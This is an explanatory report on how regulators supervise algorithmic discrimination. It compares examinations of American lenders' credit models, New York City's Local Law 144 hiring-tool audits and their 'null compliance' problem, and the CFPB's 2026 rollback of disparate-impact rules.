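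The CMA hasn't published its own evaluation of how the change affected customers. Its case page, *Investigation into Amazon's Marketplace* (2022), lists nothing after February 2024, when the CMA approved an independent trustee to monitor Amazon. The trustee reports to the CMA every six months on whether Amazon complies, not on whether customers benefit. During the consultation, someone proposed publishing regular figures on how often Amazon and the sellers that use its delivery service win the Buy Box. The CMA declined because publication wouldn't help it check compliance, but the figures would help outside researchers measure the rule's effects. The commitments end in June 2028, which may provide another natural experiment. If Amazon starts favouring Prime offers again, researchers can see whether prices, delivery and the number of offers return to their earlier levels.

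## Does supervision change what firms do?

In the UK, a trustee monitors Amazon even if nobody complains. Other regulators wait for complaints, or leave people to sue. This choice affects how firms respond to a rule, as two American examples show. Financial regulators regularly examine lenders for discrimination. In New York City, employers must publish audits of their hiring algorithms, but the city rarely checks.

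### What lenders do because examiners visit

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test their algorithms for discrimination. Regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can send examiners to a lender even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. Examiners can tell the lender to fix weaknesses, and the regulator can start formal enforcement if the lender doesn't. By contrast, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against employment discrimination, acts almost entirely on complaints.

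Every interviewee from a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. These teams usually sort models by how directly they affect customers, then look for inputs that reveal race or another protected characteristic. A former regulator had seen lenders keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs. Modellers may not use red inputs, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear link to creditworthiness. For the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans, the team also compares results between groups. If the gap is too large, many lenders search for a less discriminatory algorithm, which performs about as well but produces smaller gaps.

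Interviewees said examinations drove this work more than lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said the lender searched for alternatives mainly to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam".

Suppose a lender could switch to a less discriminatory algorithm, but doing so would reduce its profit by $200,000 a year. If it keeps its old model, it has a 1% chance each year of losing a $5 million lawsuit. That is an expected cost of $50,000 a year, so it doesn't switch. But if examiners also have a 30% chance each year of noticing the problem, which would cost the lender $1 million, the expected cost of keeping the old model rises to $350,000 a year, and the lender switches.

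The lender has a cheaper option if examiners mainly check paperwork. It can spend $30,000 on a limited search, find no acceptable alternative and write a report that satisfies the examiners. This costs $80,000 in total, including the risk of a lawsuit. Something similar seems to happen in practice. One of Black and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked as both an engineer and a regulator, said many institutions want "a credible performance" of the search.

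Even when a lender searches seriously for an alternative, its executives decide whether to use it, and the fair lending team can only advise them. Some lenders accept no loss of performance. One interviewee thought this was inconsistent, because a lender may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse to accept the same loss to reduce a gap between groups.

Some lenders also set themselves an easy test. One rated a model as low risk if the predicted gap between groups' default rates was no wider than the past gap. A model can pass this test and still be bad at telling good borrowers from bad ones within the protected group, the problem Blattner and Nelson found in American credit scores.

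### Side effects of avoiding disparate treatment

American law also forbids *disparate treatment*, which includes basing a decision on a characteristic such as race or sex. Many lenders fear that using group data to make a model fairer would count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law, but found that it strongly affects how lenders work.

Many lenders keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models. A separate team tests each model, and at some lenders the builders can't see the results. One engineer said modellers would be told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another engineer left a company partly because of this separation. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can use it, because it worries that someone who tried 150 versions could indirectly work out applicants'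 race. Kelley and colleagues found that withholding group data from a model can increase discrimination, and these lenders also withhold it from the engineers.

Lenders also avoid many of the correction methods researchers have developed, because those methods use group data in training. Most interviewees instead described *drop-one analysis*, in which the lender removes one input at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has shrunk.

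Removing one input at a time works badly when inputs overlap. Suppose a model uses applicants' years at their current address and years in their current job, and both tend to be lower in a protected group. If the lender removes one, the model relies more on the other, and the gap in approval rates shrinks only from 10 points to 9. Removing both might shrink it to 4, but the lender would have to test pairs of inputs to find that out. For a model with 500 inputs, that means testing almost 125,000 versions instead of 500.

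A few lenders search much more widely, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. One lender's lawyers accepted this because the lender used group data only to compare finished models.

Examinations also influence which characteristics lenders leave untested. Fair lending law covers several, including age and national origin, but one engineer said that lenders tested mostly for race and sex because that satisfied regulators. Another reason is that lenders lack data on some characteristics. They usually estimate race from surnames and addresses, using a method that the CFPB described in a white paper, but they have no similar method for disability. Because regulators accept estimates, lenders also have less reason to ask borrowers their race.

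Firms may have a reason not to test unless the law requires it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that voluntary testing could increase a firm's legal risk, presumably because the results could become evidence against it.

All of this evidence comes from people describing their own work. Black and colleagues looked for people with experience of testing, so they were likely to find firms that test. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some interviewees may have made their employers sound better than they are. The interviews also can't show how many people got loans because of the tests. The evidence on side effects is more convincing, because engineers and lawyers at different firms described the same problems and had little to gain by doing so.

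### A hiring law that relies on publicity

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for gaps by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. For each group, the audit reports an *impact ratio*, the figure used in the four-fifths test.

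*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 40% / 50% = 0.8, which just passes the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Its supporters expected publicity to lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to choose fairer ones.

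Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% must therefore publish an audit, while one that uses the same tool but reverses the weights doesn't have to publish anything.

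In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested the law from a job-seeker's point of view. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
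| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers published both, but the others didn't necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might be withholding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

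The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so other employers may behave differently. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. But Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits in a much longer search. After hundreds of hours, they had found 116 by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

### Why employers stay silent

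The audits that Wright and colleagues found contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. This may be because New York's hiring tools are fair, or because employers with worse results didn't publish them. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the test. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 but removed it before the students began their search.

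An employer that publishes a bad result gives the EEOC and private lawyers evidence for a discrimination case. If it doesn't publish, it risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues.

Suppose publishing a bad audit would add $300,000 to an employer's expected legal costs. If the city has a 2% chance of catching an employer that doesn't publish, the expected fine is at most about $11,000. Publishing would be the better choice for the employer only if the chance of being caught were above 55%. An employer with a good audit has no such reason to hide it and may even advertise it, so the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

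Applicants learn little when an employer publishes no results, because employers that use no hiring tool publish none either. If applicants took silence as a bad sign, employers with decent results would be under pressure to publish them.

Even a published audit can miss a problem if applicants don't state their race or sex. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, suppose another ten women applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. The women's true selection rate would then be 36%, and the ratio would be 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a failure of the four-fifths test. Some employers and auditors also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether gaps are shrinking.

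### Complaints that never arrived

The city relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants often don't know that a tool has judged them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective". The auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). One caller was advised to complain to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

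The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published audits. Employers that published nothing avoided even the department's review, which gave them another reason not to publish.

It isn't clear how much more the department could have done. Wright and colleagues say the law doesn't let it investigate without a complaint, while Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive enforcement. The department blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

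That may be changing. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money and staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). If the department starts inspecting employers that have published nothing, researchers could see whether more audits appear.

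Such a test would be useful because comparing lending with hiring doesn't isolate the effect of examinations. Lenders might test more than employers even without examinations, because fair lending law is much older and has required lenders to justify gaps between groups, while Local Law 144 only requires employers to report them.

### What the CFPB's rule changes

The CFPB's April 2026 rule weakened the lending regime by removing the "effects test", the part of Regulation B that covered disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency responsible for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had said the Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

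The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to groups that have had less access to it, and narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban matters for cases like the hypothetical bank that raised its approval rate by closing branches where many protected applicants lived. According to Rouzer, the old ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised. The new ban focuses on what lenders say, so it may not cover a branch closure.

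The CFPB changed its regulation, but only Congress can change the act. According to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently found that the act itself forbids disparate impact. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's new reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The October lawsuit over the rule is the second, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some states also intend to keep enforcing their own laws. In September, 14 state attorneys general said so in guidance that covers lending, as Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*.

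Before it amended the regulation, the CFPB said in a memo that it would stop assessing lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues think this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. If examinations matter more to lenders than lawsuits, the memo may have had a larger effect than the amendment.

Lenders now have less reason to search for less discriminatory algorithms, and some may come to see their own test results as a legal risk. But disparate treatment is still illegal, so they have as much reason as before to keep group data away from their modellers. The CFPB's changes could therefore end much of the testing without ending its main side effect, which is that modellers work without group data.

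Black and colleagues' interviews predate the rule, so they can't show whether this is happening. Mortgages may provide a comparison, because lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over them under the Fair Housing Act. If lenders cut back on testing credit card models after July 2026 but not on testing mortgage models, the rule would be a likely cause.

### Precise or flexible requirements

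Regulators never told lenders exactly how to test a model or how much performance to give up for a smaller gap between groups. One interviewee wasn't sure they had ever seen two institutions do it the same way. Some lenders used this freedom to try better methods, such as building thousands of candidate models. Others did very little. One lawyer's bank often didn't test ordinary credit models at all, partly because it found the regulators' expectations unclear.

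Several interviewees wanted a specific figure for how much performance a lender should give up to use a less discriminatory algorithm. Suppose a regulator ordered lenders to adopt any such algorithm that reduced performance by less than 1%. A lender that now accepts no loss would have to accept some. But a lender that now accepts a 2% loss might decide to accept only 1%, and one that disliked an alternative could try to report its loss as 1.1%. This wouldn't be difficult, since lenders measure performance in several ways, including overall accuracy and expected profit.

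The number would therefore help most with the lenders that do the least. A regulator could limit the harm among other lenders by making the number a minimum and having examiners ask for more from those that can afford it.

Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate the results of an audit but leaves employers room to decide whether they need one. It should probably be stricter about who needs an audit than about the calculations. Outsiders can criticise a poor test, but they have nothing to examine if an employer decides that it is exempt. The city could require every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool and how much weight it gives the result, and an inspector could check the statement. Gerchick and colleagues also suggest a central register of audits, which would make missing ones easier to spot.

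Flexible requirements work better when examiners can ask follow-up questions, but their effect then depends on who runs the regulator. The CFPB stopped most of its reviews for disparate impact with only a memo. It had to publish a proposal in November 2025, consider the comments and issue a final rule to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, and it must now defend that rule in court.
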